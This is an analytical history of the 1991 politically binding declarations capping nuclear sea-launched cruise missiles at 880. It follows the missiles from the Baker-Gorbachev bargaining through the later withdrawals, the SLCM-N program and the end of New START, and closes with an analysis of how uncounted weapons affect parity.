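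The United States had recently proposed a ceiling of 1,000. Gorbachev suggested meeting halfway, at 800. Baker replied that they should split the difference properly:

(760 + 1,000) / 2 = 880

Gorbachev agreed. A little earlier, they had settled the number of American bombers that would count as ten warheads each in the same way, choosing 150, the midpoint between 120 and 180. Neither man gave a military reason for 880. The lowest figure in Bush's directive was 875, so accepting 800 would have taken Baker outside his instructions, although the Navy planned to buy fewer than 800.

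In return for the number, Gorbachev wanted both sides to repeat their 1987 promise to look for ways to verify a limit. Otherwise, he said, they might seem to have buried the issue. Baker first confirmed that this meant only a statement of intentions. He also wanted the Soviet side to drop its demand that nuclear SLCMs be distinguishable from conventional ones, which he had objected to as a way of bringing in control over SLCMs "through the back door". Baker's report to Bush, quoted in an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes the same trade, so the American and Soviet accounts agree on the main terms.

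The remaining dispute was about range. The United States wanted the declarations to include nuclear SLCMs with ranges as short as 300 km, since these could threaten targets on the American coast. The Soviet Union had many such missiles and wanted to start at 600 km, the threshold in the SALT II protocol. Baker accepted 600 km on condition that the two sides exchange data on missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 km.

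The deal almost collapsed that same day over Tacit Rainbow. Baker reported that Gorbachev had exempted the missile without conditions and that the Soviet side then added several, which he blamed on the military. The conditions may not have been new, since the Politburo had approved a set two days earlier. The sides settled the dispute early on 19 May, hours before Baker left Moscow.

On 1 June the two presidents announced that SLCMs "will not be constrained in the START Treaty", according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990). Each side would instead make unilateral declarations, with a maximum of 880. The negotiators took another fourteen months to finish the treaty but kept this number.

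### The terms

Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, exchanged the declarations in Moscow on 31 July 1991, the day Bush and Gorbachev signed START. The State Department's *START Treaty Associated Documents* contains both texts, which are identical except that the two countries' names are swapped. Each is written as a statement of one government's own policy rather than as an agreement. In it, the government invites the other to make comparable declarations and makes its own on the understanding that the other will do so.

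| Subject | What each government promised | What it remained free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned deployments | To state every year the maximum for each of the next five years | Raise or lower the figures the following year |
| Ceiling | To declare no more than 880 deployed missiles for any one year | Store any number of missiles on land |
| Ranges of 300 to 600 km | To report every year, in confidence, how many nuclear SLCMs it had deployed | Deploy any number of them |
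| Ships and submarines | To list, in confidence, the types able to carry nuclear SLCMs | Decide how many missiles each vessel carried |
| Multiple warheads | Not to produce or deploy SLCMs with two or more nuclear weapons | Produce any number with a single weapon |
| Verification | To keep seeking acceptable and effective methods | Continue without any |

The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, prepared for the Senate and now available from the Federation of American Scientists, defined "deployed" as actually on board a surface ship or submarine. A missile in a depot next to the pier did not count. The declarations therefore covered only missiles at sea, which were easier to monitor, and did not restrict stockpiles on land. A government that wanted missiles for a breakout could store them there legally, without hiding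 them.

The lists of ships would have named classes, such as Los Angeles attack submarines or Arleigh Burke destroyers. Unlike an attribution rule, the declarations set no number of missiles for each class, and they required the list only once, on the day START entered into force.

The ban on multiple warheads was the only promise to restrict production, and it covered SLCMs of every range. The presidents' 1990 joint statement had banned only warheads that could be aimed independently, but the final 1991 wording banned any SLCM with two or more nuclear weapons, even if they would all hit the same target. Neither side had such a missile, and the United States had no plans for one.

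The promise to seek verification had little effect. The State Department told the Senate that the United States would reassess its position, but not necessarily change it, if someone found an effective way to verify compliance. Nobody had found one by then, and the two governments were no longer discussing the subject.

The annual statements were less restrictive than they looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in December 1994 the United States declares a maximum of 300 for each of the next five years. A year later it declares a maximum of 500.

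| Year beginning in December | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | |
| Second declaration | | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The Navy could have deployed 500 nuclear SLCMs from December 1995 without breaking any promise, because each government could revise its figures every year as long as they did not exceed 880. The figure of 300 for the year beginning in December 1998 was only a forecast. The United States would have broken its word by deploying more than 300 in the first year, by declaring more than 880 for any year, or by stopping its declarations while the Soviet Union continued its own.

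A government that followed these rules could still give the other side useful warning, because it would have to announce an increase before carrying it out, and a new five-year figure might reveal a building program early. But a government that planned to surprise its rival would leave the extra missiles out of its declaration.

### "Politically binding"

The texts call the declarations "politically binding". The State Department told the Senate that a legally binding commitment obliges each side to comply and gives the other side the right to enforce it under international law. International law does not govern a political commitment, so there are no rules on how a government must carry it out, change it or leave it, and a government can leave without legal penalty. Until it leaves, though, the other side has good reason to care whether it keeps its promise. The remedy for a breach is "an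 appropriate political response".

The START documents contain commitments of several strengths:

| Form | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty article | The limit of 6,000 warheads | Legally binding |
| Agreed statement | A ban on nuclear weapons on balloons and airships | Legally binding, as part of the treaty |
| Exchange of letters | A cut of at least 22 heavy Soviet ICBMs a year | Legally binding for as long as the treaty lasts |
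| Joint statement | "Ton" in the treaty means 1,000 kg | Official interpretation, outside the treaty |
| Political declaration | The ceiling of 880 nuclear SLCMs | A promise with no legal force |

The agreed statements are part of the treaty, and the two countries could change them only by amending it. One of them, about balloons, appears in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text. The joint statements, which are easy to confuse with the agreed statements, record how both governments understood particular provisions.

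Tacit restraint is weaker than any of these. A state holds back from something in the hope that its rival will do the same, but neither promises anything. Before 1991, for example, neither country had SLCMs with several nuclear weapons, but either could have started building them without breaking its word. After the declarations, a government that built one would have had to explain why it was abandoning a published policy.

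The two delegations could make a side promise legally binding when they wanted to, as their letters on heavy ICBMs show. On 30 July 1991 Nazarkin wrote to Brooks, by then his American counterpart, that the Soviet Union would cut its heavy ICBMs evenly, by at least 22 a year. It had 308 and START allowed it 154, so cutting 22 a year would take seven years, the treaty's entire reduction period. Brooks accepted and declared in his reply that the two letters together formed an agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991), Bessmertnykh then wrote to Baker to confirm that the terms were legally binding.

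The United States thus received a legally binding promise on heavy ICBMs, which worried it most, but gave only a political one on SLCMs, which worried Moscow. A defender of this arrangement could reply that satellites could count silos but not SLCMs. The Soviet Union also benefited from making a political promise instead of a legal one when it separately declared that it would not give its Backfire bomber intercontinental range.

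Legal force makes less difference between two nuclear powers than the definition suggests. No court could have compelled either of them to destroy a missile, and the practical response to a breach of START was also political, such as a protest or withdrawal. The treaty's real advantages were its inspections, a commission where each side could raise complaints, and a rule that allowed withdrawal only when extraordinary events had put a country's supreme interests at risk. A president could have abandoned the SLCM declaration simply by announcing it.

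The declarations depended mainly on reciprocity. Each government made its promise expecting the other to do the same, so a government that stopped honoring its promise had to expect its rival to stop too. That prospect would have mattered more to a government that feared the other side's missiles than to one that only wanted to keep its own.

### Why the Senate did not vote

Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act barred any action that would "obligate" the United States to reduce or limit its armaments, except through a treaty or an act of Congress. The 880 ceiling was set by neither, but the State Department argued that Section 33 did not apply because a commitment without legal force did not "obligate" the country. The Senate therefore received the declarations for information and did not vote on them, though it did vote on the treaty and its agreed statements.

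The argument depends on a narrow reading of "obligation", and the State Department's analysis does not use the word consistently. Its first paragraph on the SLCM declaration calls the annual statements a "politically binding obligation". A senator could reasonably have asked why a promise to stay below 880 missiles was not a promise to limit armaments. But the ceiling was higher than any American plan, so senators had little reason to contest the point.

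Using declarations also solved a problem that Baker had described to Gorbachev. He said Congress would ask whether any weapon limit it was asked to approve could be inspected, and he thought SLCMs could not be. Because the declarations did not need Senate approval, the administration did not have to defend a ceiling it could not verify.

Gorbachev expected the Supreme Soviet to ask about SLCMs even though they were outside the treaty. The promise to keep seeking verification was mainly for the legislature's benefit. He told Baker he could at least say that the two sides were still looking for a solution.

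### Whether the ceiling limited anything

The ceiling required no reduction in American forces. The State Department told the Senate that 880 was larger than any current or planned American inventory of long-range nuclear SLCMs. If the Navy had sent all of its roughly 350 TLAM-Ns to sea at once, it would have reached about 40% of the ceiling. The Soviet Union, with SS-N-21s on only a few submarines, was probably well below the ceiling too.

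A promise to stay below 880 for the treaty's 15-year term would still have prevented growth to the scale of nuclear deployment that Akhromeyev had feared in 1987. The Soviet Union also obtained a numerical ceiling, which it had sought for years and the United States had long refused to discuss. Baker acknowledged that the Soviet decision to accept a political statement had made the treaty possible.

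But the promise could not protect Moscow against the danger Akhromeyev had described. The United States could legally have built several thousand nuclear missiles and stored them ashore, ready to load in a crisis. The Soviets had no right to inspect anything, and they had given up their demand that nuclear missiles look different from conventional ones. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had warned Baker that without such differences neither country would have a real idea of the situation.

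Critics could therefore say that the declarations hid a dispute. Gorbachev came close to this criticism when he told Baker that a separate document on SLCMs needed some inspection mechanism to be serious. Nazarkin used the term "lip-stick compromise" for another passage of the 1987 summit statement, on missile defense, which each side then interpreted in its own way. He did not apply the term to SLCMs, where he thought the negotiators had found a solution. It fits the promise to seek verification better than the declared number, because the promise allowed Gorbachev to say that the question was still open without requiring the United States to change its position.

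Defenders of the SLCM declarations could argue that they increased openness. When the delegations closed the talks on 29 July 1991, Brooks said that START's contribution to predictability and transparency was perhaps its most important. He was referring to more than 80 types of notification, twelve kinds of inspection and a ban on encrypting missile test data, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). The SLCM declarations had a small share of the notifications and none of the inspections, so the openness argument is weaker for them than for the treaty.

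The limited openness they offered would have helped the United States more than the Soviet Union. Baker himself argued that Moscow could already follow American production through the published budget, while Washington had no such source on Soviet missiles. The confidential data on ranges between 300 and 600 km favored the United States even more, because only the Soviet Union had nuclear SLCMs in that range.

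Neither country could easily have checked the other's figures, but the declarations still had some use. After them, American analysts who received a report that a Soviet submarine was carrying more nuclear missiles than expected could have compared it with a number the Soviet government had put in writing. A government that lied would also have had to keep its false figures consistent with its later ones and with anything the other side might learn from satellites or defectors.

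The first annual declarations were due only when START entered into force. According to the Office of the Historian, that happened on 5 December 1994, more than three years after the signing. By then both governments had announced the withdrawal of their nuclear SLCMs from the fleet, and the State Department had told the Senate to expect declarations of zero.

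## What happened to the missiles after 1991

Bush and Gorbachev ordered their navies' nuclear SLCMs ashore in the autumn of 1991, about two months after their governments exchanged the declarations. They signed no agreement and arranged no inspections. The record since then is the best available evidence of how well unverified restraint works.

### Two speeches

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. It would also destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied on 5 October that the Soviet Union would take tactical nuclear weapons off its own ships, submarines and land-based naval aircraft and destroy some of them. It would also destroy all its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear land mines and warheads for tactical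 missiles. After the Soviet Union broke up that December, Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, promised to continue the reductions. Arms controllers call these announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The United States had kept nuclear SLCMs out of START partly by insisting that they were not strategic weapons. TLAM-N could fly 2,500 km, but because it was officially tactical, the Navy now had to remove it from its ships along with the nuclear depth charges.

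The two presidents acted quickly because they were worried about the security of Soviet tactical warheads rather than the naval balance. *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Woolf 2001), a study for the US Congress, traces Bush's decision to the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. The Soviet Union kept tactical warheads at hundreds of sites in Russia and the other republics, and some may have lacked the electronic controls used on strategic warheads. Analysts feared that someone might lose them, sell them or fire them without authorization. Bush's officials hoped that an American withdrawal would prompt a Soviet one. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact had also removed much of the reason for keeping short-range nuclear weapons in Europe.

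Bush invited Gorbachev to take similar steps but said he would go ahead whatever the Soviet Union did. This made his promise more unilateral than the SLCM declaration, which the United States had made on the understanding that Moscow would match it.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives moved faster than any treaty could have. According to Woolf, officials put the American package together in weeks, and Gorbachev may have compiled his in the days between Bush's speech and his own. START took 19 years from the start of negotiations in 1982 to the last reductions, or 16 counting from 1985, when the talks resumed in earnest. Its documents fill 290 pages and include 124 definitions, while the main record of what each side promised under the initiatives is the text of the speeches.

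The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, estimates that the United States withdrew 5,000 tactical warheads from deployment and Russia withdrew 13,000. The two countries destroyed the warheads much more slowly. Woolf thought Russia might have had the capacity or money to dismantle only a few hundred a year.

### Zero at sea

The US Navy had withdrawn its TLAM-Ns by mid-1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). The roughly 350 missiles went into storage. The Navy gave up the nuclear mission for surface ships but kept the option of putting the missiles back on attack submarines. Some observers thought this option helped reassure American allies in Asia.

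The declarations covered only missiles at sea, so the United States could truthfully declare zero while it kept its entire stock ashore.

The figures the two governments declared are much harder to find than the State Department's forecast of zero. The Arms Control Association's history of US–Russian agreements does not mention the SLCM declarations. A US figure of zero would fit what is known about the fleet, but there is less evidence about Russia's. Woolf cites one estimate that the Russian navy had taken its tactical weapons off deployment by the end of 1993, but the declarations gave American inspectors no right to board its vessels and check.

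A promise to keep no nuclear cruise missiles at sea is easier to check than a ceiling of 880. One confirmed nuclear missile at sea would be enough to show that a country had broken the promise, whereas showing that it had exceeded the ceiling would have required counting hundreds of missiles across a whole fleet. The change helped the United States more than Russia, because any SS-N-21 at sea would have been suspicious, while a Tomahawk was almost certainly conventional and so was not evidence of a violation.

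Bush's speech was also less formal than the declaration but stricter. If the Navy had announced a new figure and then put all its TLAM-Ns back on submarines, the United States would have broken only Bush's September promise.

### Helsinki and the talks that never opened

Nuclear SLCMs returned to the agenda in March 1997, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Helsinki to set guidelines for a third START treaty, which would have limited each side to 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads. Moscow had pressed for limits on SLCMs since the 1980s, and the missiles would have made up a larger share of the smaller arsenals. In the joint statement, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia Helsinki Summit* (1997), the presidents agreed that their experts would explore, "as separate issues", possible measures on long-range nuclear SLCMs and on tactical nuclear systems. These were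 to include steps to build confidence and increase transparency.

The pairing looks like a possible trade. Limits on SLCMs had been a Soviet demand, while the United States had more reason to worry about tactical weapons, because Russia had far more of them. But the commitment was weaker than the one made at the Washington summit ten years earlier, which had promised ceilings. The presidents now promised only that experts would explore possible measures, in the context of START III but separately from its limits.

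The experts never got the chance because the START III negotiations were to begin only after START II entered into force, and it never did. The Russian parliament had made its approval conditional on amendments to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The US Senate did not ratify the amendments, and the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty in 2002 ended any prospect of START II taking effect. The question of sea-launched cruise missiles, which negotiators had already separated from the main treaty, lapsed with START III.

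In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would unilaterally cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. "We don't need arms control negotiations to reduce our weaponry in a significant way," he said. Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, welcomed the cut but wanted a treaty that provided for verification. In 2002 the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, a very short agreement that relied on START's verification system and covered only strategic warheads.

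### The end of the ceiling and the end of TLAM-N

START expired on 5 December 2009, and the declared ceiling of 880 expired with it. Its successor, New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers. Like START, it did not limit nuclear SLCMs, but this time there was no declared ceiling on them.

In the same year, the Obama administration decided to retire TLAM-N. Its review of nuclear policy said the missile served a "redundant purpose", since the United States could deploy several other weapons to support its allies. The Navy finished retiring the missiles in 2013, 21 years after taking them off its ships.

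The two decisions make 2010 a useful test of the old arguments. In 1989 a skeptic could say that the United States called a limit on nuclear SLCMs unverifiable because it wanted to keep the missile. By 2010 it no longer wanted the missile, yet New START still did not ban it. This suggests that the Navy's other objections, such as its dislike of foreign inspectors on its ships and its wish to protect the conventional Tomahawk, had been serious in their own right. It is not proof, because the two governments were in a hurry to replace START and may not have wanted to reopen the dispute.

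The coup, the breakup of the Soviet Union and the loss of any plausible target near the sea lanes explain the withdrawals of missiles from sea much better than the 1991 declarations do. The declarations set a ceiling that required no cuts, and the first annual figures were not due until three years after Bush's speech. The Obama administration chose to retire TLAM-N after the ceiling had lapsed, so the declarations did not cause that either.

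Woolf's account of the initiatives points to the coup and the collapse of the Warsaw Pact as their causes. The declarations could plausibly have helped prepare the way. In July 1991 the two governments showed that they could make matching public promises about naval nuclear weapons without inspections, and two months later they did the same on a far larger scale. The declarations may have had a more modest effect afterward. From 1994 to 2009, a government that wanted to send its missiles back to sea would have had to declare a new number in writing first, or lie. The United States kept TLAM-N in storage throughout those years and never used its option to redeploy it, but it had no strong reason to.

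### Whether Russia kept its promises

American officials and analysts have doubted for years that Russia did everything Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised. The Arms Control Association writes that "significant questions remain" about Russian implementation. It cites a US Defense Department estimate that Russia has roughly 1,900 nonstrategic nuclear weapons and that the number is growing, while the United States has about 200, all of them gravity bombs. Delays added to the doubts, as Woolf reported some estimates that the Russian army and air force still had weapons in the field in 1996 and 1997, several years after the navy had finished withdrawing its own.

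Russian officials say they withdrew the weapons to central storage sites in Russia. They can also cite the Arms Control Association's estimate that Russia's cuts were more than twice as large as the American ones.

The Defense Department's estimate is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it looks, at least for naval weapons. Gorbachev promised to destroy only some of them and could store the rest, so a large Russian stock ashore is consistent with his speech. The United States also kept a stock ashore. The estimate would matter more for nuclear artillery shells, which he promised to destroy completely, but it is a single total for all kinds of tactical weapons. Putting a nuclear weapon on a ship in peacetime would break the naval promise, but the public evidence that the two sides have cited does not settle whether this has happened.

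The dispute is hard to resolve because the promises were made in speeches, and nobody defined which weapons they covered or agreed on a starting number or a way to count the warheads destroyed. Ten years later, Woolf found little unclassified data on how many weapons Russia had eliminated or how many remained.

In *The INF Treaty and New START*, a collection of papers from the National Institute for Public Policy, Schneider (2026) argues that Moscow has repeatedly disregarded commitments that got in the way of its nuclear plans, and that it "does not matter whether the commitments are politically or legally binding". He quotes a bipartisan congressional commission, which concluded in 2023 that Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement with the United States over the previous 20 years. He also reports that the State Department announced in 2026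 that Russia had probably exceeded New START's central limits more than once in recent years.

If Schneider is right, the record favors verified treaties over unverified promises less clearly than one might expect. His main examples are a treaty that banned a whole class of missile and New START, which provided for extensive inspections, although these had stopped in March 2020. The difference between the treaties and the promises is in what the other side could do about a suspected breach.

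In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the INF Treaty prohibited. Schneider's case that year rested on Russian press reports of the missile's range and on published photographs of its launcher. He also thought it odd to add a cruise missile that flew at about 250 meters per second to a system that already fired a much faster ballistic missile, unless the cruise missile was meant to go much farther. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own, including that an American missile defense launcher in Europe could also fire cruise missiles. The treaty's clear definitions let the two governments argue about facts, but the United States still withdrew in August 2019.

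There was no such confrontation over the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. American officials could complain, but they had no agreed text to cite and no treaty to withdraw from. Their only other option was to send their own weapons back to sea, which they had little wish to do until 2018.

### Long-range missiles return to sea

Russia's newer ship- and submarine-launched cruise missile, the Kalibr, has changed the verification problem. In October 2015, the Russian Navy fired conventionally armed Kalibrs from ships in the Caspian Sea at targets in Syria, about 1,500 km away. American officials believe the missile can also carry a nuclear warhead.

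Once Russia had a long-range conventional SLCM, American analysts had to work out how to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, as Soviet analysts had with the Tomahawk. Russian corvettes can legally carry conventional Kalibrs, and routinely do. A nuclear Kalibr would breach Gorbachev's pledge, but the pledge provides no right to inspect the ships.

The United States began its own return to nuclear SLCMs in 2018, when the Trump administration proposed a new missile known as SLCM-N. The administration's review of nuclear policy said the missile would provide a "non-strategic regional presence" and described it as a response to Russia's 9M729 that complied with American treaty commitments. The INF Treaty, still in force, prevented the United States from matching the Russian missile on land, but no treaty covered nuclear SLCMs. The administration also hoped the missile would give Russia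 a reason to negotiate about its tactical nuclear weapons.

That hope has not been fulfilled so far. Russia has refused to negotiate about its tactical weapons, which it says it needs to offset the superior conventional forces of the United States and NATO. The Biden administration doubted in 2022 that SLCM-N would give the United States any leverage by itself.

In the late 1980s, Brooks valued TLAM-N largely as a reserve for a war with the Soviet Union. The other arguments for SLCM-N are about regional conflicts, where supporters want a low-yield weapon nearby. They point out that nuclear bombers take time to load and launch from the United States, and that an enemy could strike bombers kept at forward bases. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, reportedly wrote in 2023 that a low-yield weapon of this kind would let the president respond "without visible generation",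 meaning without preparations that an enemy could see. Opponents answer that the United States already has nuclear bombs, air-launched cruise missiles and, since 2020, low-yield warheads on some Trident missiles.

The Biden administration also objected on practical grounds. It warned that nuclear missiles would take up space that attack submarines needed for conventional weapons, would require more training and maintenance, and might make it harder for the Navy to operate in key regions. Similar complaints had counted against TLAM-N. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that the missile and its warhead would cost $10 billion over the ten years to 2032, not counting later production or the cost of storing and operating the missiles.

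Congress kept the program alive against the Biden administration's wishes. The administration requested small sums in its first budget and nothing for the next three years, but Congress provided money. A law passed for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to have the missile in service by September 2034. ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) reports that Congress has since moved the deadline to 2032. The first Bush administration had used declarations in 1991 partly because they did not need the Senate's approval, but Congress's later funding showed that a president's decision to do without a weapon is hard to sustain if lawmakers want to pay for it.

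The table gives the funding for the missile, without its warhead. The figures up to 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Action in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $25 million |
| 2024 | None | $130 million |
| 2025 | None | Authorized $252 million |
| 2026 | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2027 | None | $250 million in a Senate committee's bill |

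The Arms Control Association's *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget* (2025) gives the request for 2026. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the amount enacted and shows that nothing was requested for 2027. The $250 million comes from *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans of a bill that had not become law by late November 2026.

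The second Trump administration is still interested in the project, although it requested no money for it for 2027. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency that builds American nuclear warheads, said in April 2026 that work was continuing with money from budget reconciliation, a procedure for passing spending outside the regular defense bill. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026), he expected to deliver the warhead, the W80-5, before the Navy needed it, and to ask for more money for fiscal 2028. But Senator Deb Fischer, a Republican from Nebraska, told the acting Navy secretary in May that the funding gap could put the deadline at risk.

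In October 2026 the Navy chose companies to build prototypes of a nuclear-armed cruise missile (Naval Today, *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes*, 2026). On 24 November Raytheon, which makes the Tomahawk, announced an agreement to move from early concept work to a development phase that will prepare the missile for prototype demonstrations. Its partners are Anduril, Divergent and Williams International (Naval News, *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile*, 2026). The vessels planned to carry the missile include Virginia-class attack submarines, according to Satam (2026) in *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile*.

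The program could still end before any missile goes to sea. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Mauroni (2026), in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, expects them to cancel it. He writes that neither the Biden administration nor the second Trump administration requested money for it, but the 2026 request included $1.9 billion. He may have overlooked this because much of the money went through reconciliation. His forecast is a guess about a Congress that had not yet met, and one administration has already tried and failed to cancel SLCM-N.

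As of December 2026, the US Navy has kept nuclear SLCMs off its ships for 34 years, longer than the INF Treaty lasted. For most of that time the Navy gave up little, since it had no pressing use for the missile and has had none in its stockpile for the last 13 years. If SLCM-N enters service and the Navy routinely takes it to sea, the United States will have abandoned the pledge Bush made in 1991. This would break no treaty, and it would not exceed the old ceiling unless the United States built more than twice as many missiles as it did in the 1980s.

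### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without any treaty limits on their nuclear forces. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

Before the treaty expired, Putin offered to keep to its limits voluntarily for another year if the United States did the same (summarized in *Гатилов*, a Russian state television report; Mamrov 2026). Much like the SLCM declarations of 1991, the offer made each side's restraint conditional on the other's and included no new inspections. This time Russia proposed the informal arrangement while the United States wanted a treaty. In 1990 Gorbachev had asked for something firmer than an American promise, and in 2001 Putin had wanted a treaty while George W. Bush preferred to act alone.

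Washington did not accept the offer. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper report published six months after the expiry, American officials said they wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said the United States and Russia were not discussing the subject and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

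Some restraint seems to have continued without any declaration. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that February, mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. In June Schneider, who opposed extending the treaty, wrote that the United States still appeared to be observing its limits. Gennady Gatilov, the Russian ambassador to the UN in Geneva, was more suspicious. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), published in July, he acknowledged that the United States had not announced any increase in its warheads, but said it had confirmed that it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

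The two governments were relying on tacit restraint. Neither had told the other what number it would stay below, so neither could accuse the other of breaking a promise. Without inspections, neither could check how many warheads were on the other's missiles.

Putin's offer covered only the weapons that New START had counted, so even American acceptance would not have limited SLCMs. During the year of mutual restraint, Russia could have kept deploying Kalibr missiles and the United States could have kept developing SLCM-N.

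Both sides have since said they want to talk. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on 28 September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump has sought a three-way treaty with Russia and China since his first term, but China has consistently refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller.

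On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued what they called a peace declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals. Putin told reporters afterward that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would force countries to comply with it.

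## What leaving a class of weapons uncounted does to a balance

START allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 counted warheads each, and under the declarations each could also have had up to 880 nuclear SLCMs at sea. If both had used their full START allowance, their treaty totals would have matched, but actual parity would also have depended on the missiles outside those totals.

If *C* is a country's counted total and *U* its uncounted total, its real total is *C* + *U*. When the counted totals are equal they cancel out, and the real difference between two countries is

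*U*₁ − *U*₂

An uncounted class can therefore be large without upsetting parity, as long as both sides have similar numbers. START's rule for bombers left nearly equal numbers of cruise missiles uncounted, up to 1,500 American and up to 1,440 Soviet. The SLCM forces were less evenly matched. Lewis and Postol listed 337 nuclear Tomahawks and, with a question mark, 100 SS-N-21s.

An uncounted class might disturb a balance in four ways:

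- The uncounted weapons might be a large share of the real total.
- Each side might be too unsure of the other's number to tell whether parity holds.
- Governments might shift their effort from the limited weapons to the unlimited ones.
- A small number of the uncounted weapons might be able to do something decisive.

### The uncounted share

The uncounted share of a country's force is *U* / (*C* + *U*). The table gives this share for *U* = 880, the declared ceiling, and *U* = 350, about the number of TLAM-Ns the US Navy built.

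| Counted warheads | Share if *U* is 880 | Share if *U* is 350 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (START) | 13% | 6% |
| 3,500 (upper limit of START II) | 20% | 9% |
| 1,550 (New START) | 36% | 18% |

When the counted force falls by three-quarters, the same 880 missiles make up almost three times as large a share of the total. Under the declarations, the lead would have been largest if one side had 880 missiles and the other had none. At START levels, that side would have had 6,880 weapons against 6,000, a lead of 15%. At New START levels, it would have had 2,430 against 1,550, a lead of 57%. Using Lewis and Postol's estimates of the actual forces, the American lead would have been only 4% at START levels but 14% at New START levels.

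A much larger uncounted imbalance exists today. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has 1,770 deployed strategic warheads and Russia has 1,718. Both figures exceed New START's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. But Russia also has 1,477 nonstrategic warheads, which no treaty has counted, while the United States has only about 200. These uncounted warheads make up 46% of Russia's combined total and 10% of the United States'.

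The formula treats all warheads as interchangeable, which exaggerates the Russian advantage. A short-range Russian weapon can threaten American allies but not American cities. The formula suits long-range SLCMs better. According to Lewis and Postol, the nuclear Tomahawk could deliver a warhead of up to 150 kilotons to within about 60 to 80 meters of its target, making it comparable in accuracy and yield to the best strategic weapons. Its main disadvantage was that it took hours to arrive.

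### When nobody can tell whether parity holds

A government knows the size of its own uncounted force but has to estimate its rival's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two sides have equal counted totals and the United States has 350 nuclear SLCMs. American analysts think the Soviet Union has 300, give or take 200, so the United States might be ahead by as many as 250 missiles or behind by as many as 150. Suppose also that a gap matters only if it exceeds 5% of the counted limit.

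| Counted limit | Smallest gap that matters | What American analysts could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 300 | Parity holds, whatever the true Soviet number |
| 3,500 | 175 | The United States might be significantly ahead but is not significantly behind |
| 1,550 | 78 | The United States might be significantly ahead or significantly behind |

If *D* is the estimated gap, *e* the possible error and *M* the margin that matters, analysts can be sure of parity only if

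|*D*| + *e* ≤ *M*

If the error in estimating the uncounted weapons is larger than the margin allowed for parity, analysts could never confirm parity, even if their best estimate is that the two forces are exactly equal. They might still recognize a very large gap. Soviet analysts would have had the same problem with the Tomahawk.

Errors in estimating SLCM numbers could have been large. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the number of Soviet nuclear SLCMs in existence would remain uncertain, as would, to a lesser extent, the number deployed. Counting launchers gave only a loose upper bound, since ten destroyers with 61 launch cells each could in principle have carried 610 nuclear missiles, far more than the American stock. Lewis and Postol wrote that it was difficult or impossible to know whether a Soviet attack submarine off the American coast carried many torpedoes and a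 few cruise missiles or the reverse.

This uncertainty can drive an arms race. Suppose both sides have 300 missiles and each can misjudge the other's total by 200. If the United States builds enough to match the highest plausible Soviet number, it will have 500. The Soviet Union then has to allow for 700 and builds that many, and the United States responds with 900, which is above the declared ceiling.

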